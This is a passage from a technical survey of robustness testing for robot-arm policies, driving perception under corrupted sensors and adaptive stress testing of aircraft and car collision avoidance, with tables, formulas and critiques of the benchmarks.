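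Comparisons between severity levels are safer. As motion blur went from mild to strong, π0.5 fell from 65.0% to 0.5%, while TBD-VLA, which builds its movements by a different method, fell only from 65.5% to 64.5%.

The two benchmarks also give different results for noise in the hand position. In *LIBERO-RIG*, 5 cm of noise lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by two points. In *LIBERO-MOR*, the same amount, with more rotational noise, reduced its score to 11.5%. The noise in *LIBERO-MOR* probably disturbed the arm's actual motion. UniVLA scored 55.0% there when zeros replaced all the state readings, but 11.0% with a noisy hand position. A policy that can work without the readings should not do that much worse when they are noisy.

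Delayed commands hurt performance in both projects. In a pilot for *LIBERO-RIG*, OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97% to 1% when commands arrived 400 milliseconds late. Cui and colleagues left delay out of the final benchmark because engineers can fix it without changing the policy, by making the software wait for the arm to settle before it requests new movements. *LIBERO-MOR* includes delay. Both choices are defensible, but including or excluding delay changes what the average score measures.

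### Why training on altered images doesn't fix the arm

*Robustness training* means training a policy on deliberately altered examples so that it copes with similar changes later. *LIBERO-Plus* introduced OFT-Plus, a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained further on that paper's perturbations. In *LIBERO-RIG*, OFT-Plus beat the original by 19.7 points with the outside camera moved, 16.6 with that camera twisted and 4.8 with a different lens. On each of the other eight axes, the two scored within two points of each other.

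Training on altered images teaches a policy to produce the right movement from an unusual image. When a calibration error rotates the arm's movements, though, the first image is identical to the one in a normal run, so the policy gives its normal command and the arm goes the wrong way. Later images show the gripper off course, so a policy could learn to correct itself. But it would need examples of an arm going off course and recovering, and altering the images in successful demonstrations doesn't supply them.

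Visibility is only part of the explanation. A displaced wrist camera, a shifted base and a raised table all change the images, yet OFT-Plus gained almost nothing on any of them. LIBERO-Plus moves only the outside camera. The training seems to have helped only with the kinds of change it included.

Cui and colleagues saw something similar when they trained OpenVLA-OFT themselves on demonstrations replayed with randomly altered cameras. Performance with altered cameras improved on two suites, but performance on faults that leave the images unchanged did not. Success on unaltered LIBERO-Long tasks fell to 69%. A different mix of data brought it back to 85% but lost most of the camera gains. The pilot was small, with ten attempts per task, and OFT-Plus shows that such training does not have to reduce success on unaltered tasks.

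A calibration error is easier to correct in software than by retraining. A technician can measure the angle of the error and apply the opposite rotation. When the researchers replayed human demonstrations with this correction, the arm succeeded about as often as usual, even with an error of 25°.

### What a rising LIBERO-Plus score means

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen quickly since 2025. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists OpenVLA at 15.6% and OpenVLA-OFT at 69.6% on the published set of altered tasks. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reported 87.8% for a *world-action model*, a policy that learns to predict how the scene will change as well as how to move. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) reported 94.6%. All of these policies were trained on the original LIBERO demonstrations, not on LIBERO-Plus's altered scenes.

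*ZimaBlue* (2026) directly compares the two kinds of training on the same model, which scored 86.7% after training on the original demonstrations and 92.0% after training on the LIBERO-Plus training set. New models don't always score higher. *Leap-VLA* (2026), also from November, reported 69.2%.

| Policy | Score published | LIBERO training data | LIBERO-Plus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 2025 | Original only | 15.6% |
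| OpenVLA-OFT | 2025 | Original only | 69.6% |
| ZimaBlue | September 2026 | Original only | 86.7% |
| ΔWAM | October 2026 | Original only | 87.8% |
| Leap-VLA | November 2026 | Original only | 69.2% |
| CogACT2 | November 2026 | Original only | 94.6% |
| ZimaBlue | September 2026 | Includes altered scenes | 92.0% |

The best score from a model trained without altered LIBERO scenes is now higher than ZimaBlue's score with them, so training on the test's own perturbations can't explain all of the progress. Some of it probably comes from broader training. Liang and colleagues first trained CogACT2 on about 9,800 hours of demonstrations from many robots, none of it tailored to the benchmark. Those recordings may include many of the camera angles and lighting conditions that LIBERO-Plus tests. If so, the policy has improved, but its score isn't evidence that it can handle conditions unlike any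 in its training. A fairly high score doesn't require large amounts of robot data, however. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.1% without any robot pretraining, on a fixed sample of 15% of the tasks.

Developers can also fit a policy to a known stress test without training on it. *ΔWAM* compares using 0, 4 and 8 trial variations of each recorded movement during training, which gave LIBERO-Plus scores of 79.0%, 85.1% and 87.8%, and the final policy uses eight. Yu and colleagues tried five training targets for one design, with LIBERO-Plus scores from 44.6% to 64.5%, and used the best in their main comparison. These may be good design choices, but choosing by the test score tends to inflate that score, as it does on LIBERO itself.

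One way to check whether a policy's robustness carries over is to run it on a different stress test. In *ChangeWAM*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) added the same training method to an existing policy, which gained 11.13 points on LIBERO-Plus but only 3.93 on LIBERO-PRO. The smaller gain may partly reflect harder tasks. The results in *LIBERO-RIG* are also mixed. π0.5 and Cosmos Policy, which scored 85.7% and 82.2% on LIBERO-Plus according to *ΔWAM*, had the two best averages across the hardware faults, but Cosmos Policy was the worst of the eight policies when the control speed changed.

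Small differences between published LIBERO-Plus scores mean little, because laboratories run the benchmark differently. *ELMO* (2026) reports that the instructions can include labels from the file names, such as a code for the camera position, after the task description. *GenPA* (2026) also describes removing such labels before testing. A policy that receives them gets strange wording even in tests meant to change only the camera. *ΔWAM* lists a published score of 53.6% for π0 and a rerun score of 69.4%. Most of the difference comes from camera changes and new start poses.

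ΔWAM's total of 87.8% is doubtful. Its scores on the seven kinds of change average 83.4%. The total pools all tasks, so it can differ from that average if some kinds of change have more tasks than others. But in the same comparison, π0.5's total is slightly below the average of its seven scores, while ΔWAM's is more than four points above. ΔWAM also scored only 58.4% on changed layouts, compared with 85.7% for π0.5. This makes π0.5 the better choice for a robot that has to find objects in new places, despite its lower total.

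*LIBERO-RIG* could become a training target in the same way. Cui and colleagues are releasing the exact fault values for every attempt so that other laboratories can repeat the test, but developers can also train on those values. Testers would expose a policy fitted to the published values by drawing new ones, but to expose a policy trained only on the same eleven kinds of fault, they would also need faults that the developers did not know about.

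## Driving perception with noisy, blocked and missing sensors

Researchers usually test what a self-driving car's software perceives separately from how the car drives. They take a recorded drive, deliberately damage the sensor data, and check which road users the software still detects. The nuScenes-C test, part of the RoboBEV project and described in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024), set a pattern for several later tests. These tests are not closed loop, because the software's mistakes don't change the recording.

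### What the software has to find

nuScenes-C alters nuScenes, a public set of recordings from cars in city traffic. Each car carried six cameras that together covered every direction, five radars and a lidar. A *lidar* sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, so each returning pulse gives one point on a nearby surface. From the images, the lidar points or both, a detector has to draw a three-dimensional box around every vehicle, pedestrian and other object, and estimate its heading and speed. Cameras don't measure distance, so the software has to infer it. Lidar measures distance directly but gives only a few points on a faraway car.

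The usual measure is the nuScenes Detection Score, or NDS, which runs from 0 to 1. Half of it is the mean average precision (mAP), which is high when a detector finds most objects and invents few. The other half depends on five average errors in the objects it did find: position, size, heading, speed and attributes, such as whether a car is parked. In symbols,

NDS = 0.5 × mAP + 0.1 × Σ(1 − error),

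where the sum covers the five errors and any error above 1 counts as 1. A detector that misses most objects can therefore keep a fair score if it describes the rest accurately.

### Making 866,736 damaged images

Xie and colleagues took six images from each of 6,019 moments in the nuScenes validation recordings. They altered each image with eight types of corruption at three severities, which gives 6,019 × 6 × 24 = 866,736 altered images.

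| Corruption | Change to the images | Easy, moderate and hard |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Raises the brightness | By 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1 |
| Dark | Dims the image | To 50%, 40% and 30% |
| Fog | Overlays artificial haze | Thicker at each level |
| Snow | Overlays artificial flakes | Heavier at each level |
| Motion blur | Smears the image | Wider smear at each level |
| Colour quantisation | Stores each colour with fewer bits | Fewer bits at each level |
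| Camera crash | Removes every image from some cameras | 2, 4 and 5 of the 6 cameras |
| Frame lost | Removes single images at random | 33%, 67% and 83% of images |

The method comes from image classification. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), Hendrycks and Dietterich added simulated faults, such as motion blur and compression, to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Xie and colleagues took their graded severity levels from that work and modelled their two robustness measures on it.

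### Noise, dirt and missing returns

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) includes several kinds of pixel noise, which is not among the eight corruptions. For the simplest, Gaussian noise, the software draws a random number for each colour value of each pixel from a bell curve centred on zero. It adds that number to the stored value and limits the result to the range 0 to 255. A wider curve gives a higher severity. But a real camera produces most of its visible noise in dim light, when the picture is also dark and often blurred by a long exposure, and adding noise to a sunny image reproduces neither the darkness nor the blur.

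*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models* (Yan, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) simulates lidar noise by shifting 20% of the points at random or scattering false points through the scene.

For a dead camera, the software deletes the image or sets every pixel to zero. A blocked camera takes more work. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, released Occluded nuScenes in October 2025, with dirt, water, scratches and thin soiling on the lens. To add dirt, their software divides the image into a 10 × 10 grid, places patches in the cells and makes them stronger where the image is bright. It then combines three layers of patches:

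new pixel = old pixel + α × (M₀ + M₁ + M₂), cut off at 0 and 255.

Here M₀, M₁ and M₂ are the layers and α is their opacity, from 0.1 for light dirt to 0.3 for heavy dirt. The formula treats each frame separately, but real dirt stays on the same part of the lens and builds up over many frames. A completely black image also doesn't represent a camera that freezes and keeps sending an old picture, which may be harder for the car to notice. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their occlusions only approximate real ones.

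*Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) imitates missing lidar returns by deleting points. For dust or insects on the sensor, it picks some laser beams at random and deletes every point from them. For dark paint, which reflects laser light poorly, it deletes a set percentage of the points on vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles. But real dark paint affects only dark cars, so if a quarter of the returns from vehicles go missing on a real street, one car in four may have vanished. The simulation instead removes a quarter of the points from every car, which leaves them all partly visible.

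Weather also removes distant points first. Lambertenghi and colleagues model this by keeping a point at distance d with probability e^(−αd). With α = 0.02 per metre, 82% of points survive at 10 metres but only 37% at 50 metres. Occluded nuScenes instead deletes points evenly at all distances to imitate fog or heavy rain. This method also leaves out the false points that real fog produces when droplets near the car reflect the laser.

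### More accurate but less resilient

Xie and colleagues use two measures. The *corruption error* compares a detector's shortfall from a perfect score with that of a baseline detector. For corruption i, summed over the three severities l,

CEᵢ = Σ(1 − NDSᵢₗ) / Σ(1 − NDSᵢₗ of the baseline).

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all eight corruptions, and lower is better. The baseline is DETR3D, a camera-only detector, so its mCE is 100%.

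The *resilience rate* is the share of its own clean score that a detector keeps:

RRᵢ = Σ NDSᵢₗ / (3 × NDS on clean images).

The mean resilience rate (mRR) is the average resilience rate over the eight corruptions, and higher is better. The two measures can disagree, as they do for DETR3D and a more accurate detector, Sparse4D. The scores for corrupted images below are calculated from the published rates.

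| | Clean NDS | Dark | Snow | Average of eight | mRR | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.422 | 0.279 | 0.191 | 0.299 | 70.8% | 100.0% |
| Sparse4D | 0.544 | 0.251 | 0.226 | 0.299 | 55.0% | 100.0% |

In the dark, Sparse4D keeps 0.251/0.544, or 46%, of its clean score, while DETR3D keeps 66%. Sparse4D is also slightly worse in absolute terms, with a corruption error of (1 − 0.251)/(1 − 0.279), or about 104%. Averaged over all eight corruptions, the two models score about the same. Someone who chose Sparse4D, the less resilient model, would therefore get a 12-point lead in clean conditions without doing worse on average under corruption.

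The resilience rate can also make detectors that perform poorly on clean images look robust. The highest mRR in the benchmark, 76.9%, belongs to a detector that scored only 0.262 on clean images. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports the same problem with a relative measure of collisions. The driving model OpenEMMA looked stable under corruption because its collision rate was already high without corruption.

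### Which corruptions do the most damage

The table gives resilience rates in percent. The first row averages the 22 camera-only detectors for which Xie and colleagues list results by corruption.

| | Bright | Fog | Colour | Camera crash | Motion blur | Frame lost | Dark | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 22 | 79 | 77 | 69 | 66 | 59 | 57 | 45 | 35 |
| PETR | 85 | 81 | 65 | 64 | 55 | 61 | 51 | 58 |
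| BEVerse | 57 | 60 | 56 | 68 | 57 | 65 | 13 | 14 |

These versions of PETR and BEVerse scored almost the same on clean images, 0.455 and 0.467, but BEVerse nearly stopped working in the dark and in snow. Unlike PETR, BEVerse first estimates a distance for every pixel. Xie and colleagues found that snow and darkness make such estimates less accurate, and that detectors relying on them lose the most performance. The distance estimates may not be the only cause, because the two detectors also use different image networks, and BEVerse's type did badly in changed light elsewhere in the benchmark.

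How much a corruption changes the pixels is a poor predictor of how much it harms detection. Motion blur hardly altered the overall distribution of pixel values but lowered detectors' scores by 41%. Fog and extra brightness altered the distribution much more and lowered scores the least.

In the camera crash test, detectors kept 66% of their score even though 61% of the cameras were missing on average. This was possible because half of the NDS depends on how well a detector describes the objects it found. That half doesn't measure whether the detector missed a car approaching from the side with no camera, so the result is less reassuring than it looks.

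Training on the corruptions improved some of these results. DETR3D's score rose from 0.191 to 0.383 in snow, but only from 0.286 to 0.296 with crashed cameras, and it fell with lost frames. Training on altered images can't replace a missing view. Xie and colleagues add that the eight corruptions are no longer a fair test of a model that was trained on them.

### When a second sensor helps

Combining cameras with lidar can compensate for poor camera images. BEVFusion, a detector that can use either sensor or both, scored 0.412 with cameras, 0.693 with lidar and 0.714 with both. When the images were dark, the camera-only version fell to 0.108, while the combined version still scored 0.679, slightly worse than lidar alone. With completely black images, the combined version scored 0.680.

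Losing the lidar is far worse. When Xie and colleagues deleted all the lidar points, the combined detectors' NDS fell to zero. They therefore kept the points in a 90-degree wedge in front of the car and deleted the rest. BEVFusion's mAP still fell from 0.685 to 0.079, and the mAP of TransFusion, a similar detector, fell from 0.645 to 0.034.

The cameras were working normally in this test. The version of BEVFusion trained on cameras alone reached an mAP of 0.356, more than four times that of the combined detector without lidar, so the images contained enough information to find many of the objects. The combined detector had learned to depend on the lidar and couldn't use the images without it. The NDS understates the drop, because BEVFusion kept 47% of its NDS but only 12% of its mAP.

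nuScenes-C never damages both kinds of sensor at once. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-Bench*, tested six combined detectors on 16 corruptions. Two affect only the cameras, three only the lidar, and five, including snow and fog, affect both. The other six pair a camera fault with a lidar fault.

Crashed cameras, lost frames and incomplete lidar echoes each reduced performance only slightly on their own, but deleting whole lidar beams caused large losses even with perfect images. Performance also fell sharply when a camera fault and incomplete echoes occurred together, most likely because each sensor had been compensating for the other. Testing one sensor at a time would have missed this combined effect, much as tests of single changes missed some failures of robot arms.

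Fog had little effect at a visibility of 300 or 150 metres, but performance dropped steeply at 50 metres. Averaging the three severities would hide that threshold.

Again, the detector with the best clean score wasn't the most resilient. Is-Fusion scored 74.0% on clean data and kept an average of 62.1% of that score under corruption, while CMT scored 72.9% and kept 67.2%. CMT therefore had the higher average score under corruption, at about 49% to Is-Fusion's 46%, whereas DETR3D was more resilient without scoring higher in bad conditions.

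Robo3D covers only lidar and tests 34 models for detection or segmentation (labelling every point). Its eight corruptions are fog, wet ground, snow, motion blur, missing beams, interference from other lidars, incomplete echoes and a change to a sparser sensor. Kong and colleagues found that more accurate models generally had lower corruption errors, but resilience rates stayed flat or fell as accuracy rose. Like Yan and colleagues, they found that models that sort the points into small three-dimensional cells are generally more robust than those that flatten them into an image.

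Occluded nuScenes extends this kind of testing to radar, with scripts that switch off one of the five units, delete some radar points or add noise. In the published trials, occlusion lowered BEVFusion's mAP from 56.6% to 48.6%. The score for SimpleBEV, which marks the areas that vehicles occupy, fell from 47.4% to 34.3%. Each model has only one occluded score and the two perform different tasks, so these results don't show which occlusions do the most harm.

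### Does artificial weather predict real weather?

For *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) drove about 700 km around Beijing in the winter of 2023 to 2024 and recorded real snow, fog, glare and tunnels. They trained detectors on their clear-weather recordings, then tested them on the real bad-weather recordings and on other clear recordings that they had altered with four published corruption toolkits, including Robo3D.

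The table gives the average precision for cars, in percent, of SMOKE, a camera detector, and PointPillars, a lidar detector. Each simulated range covers the three toolkits that apply to that sensor.

| | Light snow | Moderate snow | Fog | Strong light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, real | 25.2 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 22.4 |
| Camera, simulated | 21.8 to 31.4 | 15.4 to 22.4 | 22.7 to 30.6 | 15.5 to 31.5 |
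| Lidar, real | 54.1 | 58.2 | 37.6 | 31.1 |
| Lidar, simulated | 15.1 to 33.2 | 18.6 to 33.2 | 24.4 | 24.6 to 33.2 |

For the camera, the simulations were about right in light snow, too optimistic in moderate snow and far too optimistic in fog. For lidar, they look far too pessimistic in snow, but that comparison is doubtful. A score of 33.2 recurs wherever a toolkit has no matching lidar fault, so it is presumably PointPillars's score on the unaltered recordings. If so, the detector scored much higher in real snow than in clear weather, which is hard to believe unless the snowy recordings had easier traffic. Wang and colleagues altered one set of scenes and recorded the real weather in another, so differences in traffic, distance and time of day affect every comparison.

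The camera result in fog is harder to dismiss. By the same reasoning, SMOKE appears to score 38.8 on unaltered images, so it kept about 20% of its score in real fog and 59% to 79% in the simulations. PointPillars didn't find the foggy scenes harder than the clear ones, so difficult traffic is an unlikely explanation for SMOKE's drop. nuScenes-C also ranks fog among the mildest corruptions, and SMOKE's result in real fog is a reason to doubt that ranking.

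To compare their artificial corruptions with real darkness, Xie and colleagues trained a camera detector only on daytime images and tested it at night. Its NDS was 0.085, compared with 0.387 by day. Adding the corruptions to the training images raised the night score to 0.125, a relative gain of 46% that closed only about 13% of the gap between night and day. The corrupted images therefore resemble real darkness only slightly.

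### Lost detections and crashes

A detection score can fall without the car crashing more often. The NDS gives a parked car behind the vehicle the same weight as one directly ahead, so a sensor fault can lower the score a lot through errors on objects the car would never have hit. Missing one pedestrian barely changes the average, even when that miss could cause a crash.

*Hidden Hazards* (November 2026) builds a test around this. The software finds the nearest hazard in the camera image and covers it with glare or dirt. It then puts the same fault, at the same height and severity, on the opposite side of the image. The test compares the number of scenes in which the planned path leads to a collision only with the fault present to the number in which it does so only without the fault. *GWMDriveVLA* (November 2026) scores four-second paths planned from blurred, dimmed, compressed or noisy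 images. Both tests measure something closer to driving than the NDS does, but the other traffic is recorded and can't react to the car.

Lambertenghi and colleagues measured both how many detections were lost and how the car drove. They first perturbed a recording of sensor data from a public street with parked cars, then applied the same perturbations to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove along that street at 20 km/h. They tested two driving systems, one that turned camera images directly into steering and one that detected obstacles with lidar and planned a path around them.

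Lambertenghi and colleagues counted how many of the lidar system's usual detections remained when they altered the recording. One way of thinning out the points removed up to 35% of the detections, but the car completed the route even at the highest severity. Random noise on the points belonging to detected objects reduced detections by at most about 5%, yet the car collided at all three severities. During real runs, vehicles briefly vanished from the detector's output and reappeared. The researchers suggest that these gaps kept the planner from producing a stable path.

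Across the lidar perturbations, the rank correlation between lost detections and failed drives was 0.40, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.61. For the camera system, the correlation between steering error on the recording and failed drives was 0.56. Errors on recorded data therefore partly predicted failed drives, but not well enough to identify the dangerous faults. For example, Gaussian noise at the highest severity didn't stop the camera-driven car, while JPEG compression made it oversteer at the three highest severities.

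The study also reports that none of the five worst camera perturbations on the recording were among the five worst on the road. This comparison is weak evidence because the car made only 119 runs, about one per setting. With one run, the failure rate is either 0% or 100%, so many settings tie for worst. The results also come from one car on one street at low speed.

Lambertenghi and colleagues then trained the camera system further on artificially perturbed images and tested it with real mud on the windscreen, raindrops, sun glare and a wet road. It completed all 12 runs, while the original system completed one of 12. Crude artificial faults can help in training even when they predict real performance poorly. But both systems had learned to drive on the same street, so the result doesn't show how well the retrained system would drive with mud or glare somewhere new.

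## Searching for the likeliest failures of an aircraft collision-avoidance system

In most of the tests so far, researchers chose the faults and their severity in advance. This works less well for a mature safety system, which already handles the situations its designers thought of and fails only after rare sequences of events. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) used an algorithm to search for such sequences in prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing.

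### What ACAS X does

ACAS X tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot how to avoid a possible collision, usually 20 to 40 seconds ahead. Its instructions, called *resolution advisories*, are purely vertical in the version tested, such as "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". The system can later strengthen or reverse an instruction. When both aircraft carry the system, the two units exchange messages so that they don't send both pilots in the same vertical direction.

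Lee and colleagues searched for *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. These are rare even in simulated encounters between aircraft on conflicting paths. Across about six million such encounters, near collisions occurred in about 2.2 of every 10,000 with the older system, TCAS, and about 1.7 with ACAS X. The developers wanted to know how the remaining ones happen.

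### The search as a series of decisions

Almost any safety system will fail in extreme enough conditions. No driver could avoid an oncoming car that swerves into their lane at the last moment. A search for any failure may therefore return far-fetched ones. *Adaptive stress testing* instead looks for the likeliest failure, meaning the most probable sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail.

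A *disturbance* is a random influence on the system from its surroundings. In the ACAS X tests, the disturbances were the pilots' own choices of turn, climb and speed when they weren't following an advisory. The starting positions came from a statistical model of US air traffic and stayed fixed during each search. Every simulated second, the search algorithm picked a disturbance. The simulator then moved the aircraft, ran ACAS X on each one and worked out the pilots' responses. It returned the probability of the disturbance, the distance between the aircraft and whether a near collision had occurred. Each run ended at a near collision or after 50 seconds.

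Mathematicians call a problem like this a *Markov decision process*: an agent repeatedly chooses an action, the state of the world changes, and the agent collects a reward. Here the agent is the search algorithm, and its reward for choosing disturbance x in state s is

- R_E, if the run has ended in a failure;
- −d, if the run has ended without a failure;
- log p(x | s), at every step before the end.

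R_E is a fixed bonus, zero or more, for finding a failure. The miss distance d is the closest the aircraft came to each other, and a run that misses by 200 feet scores better than one that misses by 2,000. Without this term, the algorithm would have no basis for choosing which runs without a failure to refine. The last term, the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, is close to zero for ordinary flying and very negative for strange flying. Every failure earns the same bonus, so once the algorithm has found one, it can improve its score only by finding a more probable one.

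Adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying probabilities. Suppose a second aircraft is approaching from above, a run lasts three steps, and R_E is zero. The table uses natural logarithms.

| What the second aircraft does | Probability of each step | Product | Sum of logs | Reward at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flies normally, then dives hard and collides | 0.9, 0.9, 0.001 | 0.00081 | −7.1 | 0 | −7.1 |
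| Descends steadily and collides | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.008 | −4.8 | 0 | −4.8 |
| Flies normally and passes 300 feet above | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.3 | −300 | −300.3 |

The steady descent scores highest because it is about ten times as likely as the dive. An algorithm that looked only one step ahead would have started with normal flight and ended with the dive or the miss. The example also shows why the gap between R_E and −d has to be large. If the penalty for a miss were only 2 points instead of 300, the miss would score higher than either collision.

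The probabilities in the real tests are harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues give a value of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one near collision. Because turn and climb rates vary continuously, this is a *probability density* rather than the chance that the encounter will happen. Its size depends on the units of measurement, and it doesn't account for how likely the starting positions were, but we can use it to compare runs from the same start.

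### Tree search

The FAA supplied ACAS X as compiled software with its internal state hidden, so the algorithm couldn't save a run halfway and resume from there. Lee and colleagues solved this by having the algorithm choose *seeds*, the numbers that initialize a random-number generator. The same seeds produce the same disturbances, so replaying a list of seeds brings the simulator back to the same point.

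The algorithm, a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*, arranges these lists as a tree in which each branch is one seed. At a point it has visited N times, it usually follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n),

where Q is the average total reward from that branch onward, n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the branch, and c sets how strongly it favours branches it has rarely tried. It adds a new seed whenever a point has fewer than 0.5 × N^0.85 branches, which allows about 25 after 100 visits. When it reaches a point that isn't in the tree yet, it adds the point, finishes the run with random seeds and updates the averages along the path. It also keeps a record of the best run so far.

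### The near collisions it found

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 runs each, and found near collisions in 18. They also searched 100 three-aircraft encounters, with 1,000 runs each, and found near collisions in 25. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, ordinary random simulation found no near collisions in the same computing time as the search. The 18% isn't an estimate of how often the system fails in service, because the method deliberately looks for failures and the researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to a near collision.

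In one case, ACAS X told a pilot to climb. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first advisory, and the two aircraft crossed in altitude during that delay, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed the instruction too late to prevent a near collision 36 seconds into the encounter.

Other cases involved pilots who first flew against the advisory, or who suddenly climbed or dived towards an aircraft they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues consider such flying extremely rare, and rarer than their model implies. The simulator left out the warning about nearby traffic that real pilots get before the first advisory. The algorithm searches for the most likely failure under the model, so errors in the model's probabilities can change which failure it finds.

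One of the three-aircraft results revealed a design problem. ACAS X units coordinate in pairs, and in these encounters each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three pilots then got an instruction to follow the same climb rate, so the aircraft kept getting closer without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, and both they and the TCAS developers were working on it. The result is good evidence that the method can find real design faults, but not that it can find faults the engineers have missed. The starting positions were also artificial, with the three aircraft spaced evenly around a circle and all heading for its centre.

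### Cases where only one system fails

An engineer replacing TCAS with ACAS X especially wants to know where the new system does worse. *Differential adaptive stress testing* runs two copies of the simulator, one with each system, using the same seeds. The simulated pilots behave identically until the systems give different advice. To find encounters where only ACAS X fails, the reward at the end is

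(R_E if ACAS X fails, otherwise −d₁) − (R_E if TCAS fails, otherwise −d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the miss distances with ACAS X and TCAS. The log-probabilities from both simulators are added along the way, as before.

Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best runs from each. They found 28 runs in which only ACAS X had a near collision. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 in which only TCAS did. They describe this 39% difference as reassuring, since random simulations also favour ACAS X. But runs from the same start tend to be similar, so counting starts gives a better comparison. The ACAS X failures came from 10 starts and the TCAS failures from 22. If the two systems were equally prone to such failures, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The six million random encounters are much stronger evidence that ACAS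 X is safer.

The differential search is more useful for explaining how the systems differ. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which spares pilots many unnecessary alerts but leaves them less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In one encounter, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. The aircraft had a near collision with ACAS X, but TCAS prevented it by alerting both pilots earlier. In another encounter, two aircraft met almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS reversed its advisories, and the pilots' delayed responses made the aircraft cross in altitude three times. This led to a near collision that ACAS X avoided. Alerting earlier would help ACAS X in encounters like the fast climb, but pilots would get more unnecessary alerts in other encounters.

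### A car at a pedestrian crossing

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated self-driving car approaching a crossing at 25 miles per hour. The disturbances were the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and speed.

The researchers compared tree search with *deep reinforcement learning*, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. The network can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones, whereas a tree stores separate results for each branch. In the table, a reward closer to zero means a more likely collision.

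| Start | Tree search, simulator steps | Network, simulator steps | Tree search, reward | Network, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, close to the lane | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, farther back | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Koren and colleagues' claim that the network needed less than 1% as many steps as tree search holds for two of the three starts. With the pedestrian farther back, the network needed 43% as many. For these comparisons, they multiplied the average for tree search by 100 to represent the repeated runs needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search from that start took about 18,500 steps to find a collision, far fewer than the network used. The network's advantage in finding likelier collisions is clearer, since it got a better reward than tree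 search from all three starts.

However, neither algorithm was strictly optimizing for the most likely collision. Instead of log p, the reward at each step was −log(1 + M), where M is a disturbance's distance from the average in standard deviations. In the bell-curve model that the researchers used, log p falls in proportion to M², so four disturbances of one standard deviation each are about 400 times as likely as one disturbance of four standard deviations and three of zero. But the total penalty is 2.8 for the four small disturbances and 1.6 for the single large one, so the less likely sequence gets the higher reward.

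A later version by Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, uses a network that retains information about its earlier disturbances, so it needs no access to the simulator's internal state. A single network also covers a range of starting positions and speeds, whereas the earlier version needed a new one for each start. The method is still in use, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) presents it as a way to test ships' control systems.

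### Unavoidable and repeated crashes

Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for the collisions in two of their three cases, so those collisions didn't show how to improve the car. The third case, in which the pedestrian was farther back, exposed a fault in the car, which ignored anyone who hadn't yet stepped into the road.

This problem follows from the objective, because the better a car drives, the more likely it is that its most probable remaining collision is one that no car could avoid. Searching for a maximum also encourages repetition, since small variations on the best run have almost the same reward. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) similarly criticizes failure-search methods in general for tending to settle on one type of failure.

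*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated both problems in a simulation with two cars and two pedestrians. All 25 failures the standard method returned were of one type, in which the leading car had stopped and a pedestrian then moved too close to it.

They solved this by putting knowledge about driving into the reward. To deal with unavoidable crashes, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for keeping a safe distance and responding to danger. A collision counted as a failure only if the car broke the rules for more than a set share of the run. In a test with one pedestrian, the standard reward mostly produced collisions in which the car had followed the rules. With the new reward, the car had broken them in every collision, usually for more than a quarter of the run.

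The numbers in the rules determine which collisions count. Under these rules, a car travelling at 11 metres per second towards a stationary one needs a gap of about 9 metres if it responds instantly, as Corso and colleagues assumed. If it takes one second to respond, it needs about 22 metres, so a 15-metre gap would no longer be safe.

To reduce repetition, Corso and colleagues added a bonus for failures whose paths differ from those already found. With two cars and two pedestrians, the 25 failures then included four in which the leading car braked too little for a pedestrian and six in which the second car got too close to the first. A pedestrian still caused the other 15. Combining the bonus with the driving rules might have removed those 15, but the researchers hadn't yet done so. The bonus also changes the goal of the search, since an unusual failure can now score higher than a more likely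 one.

### Newer searches for varied and realistic failures

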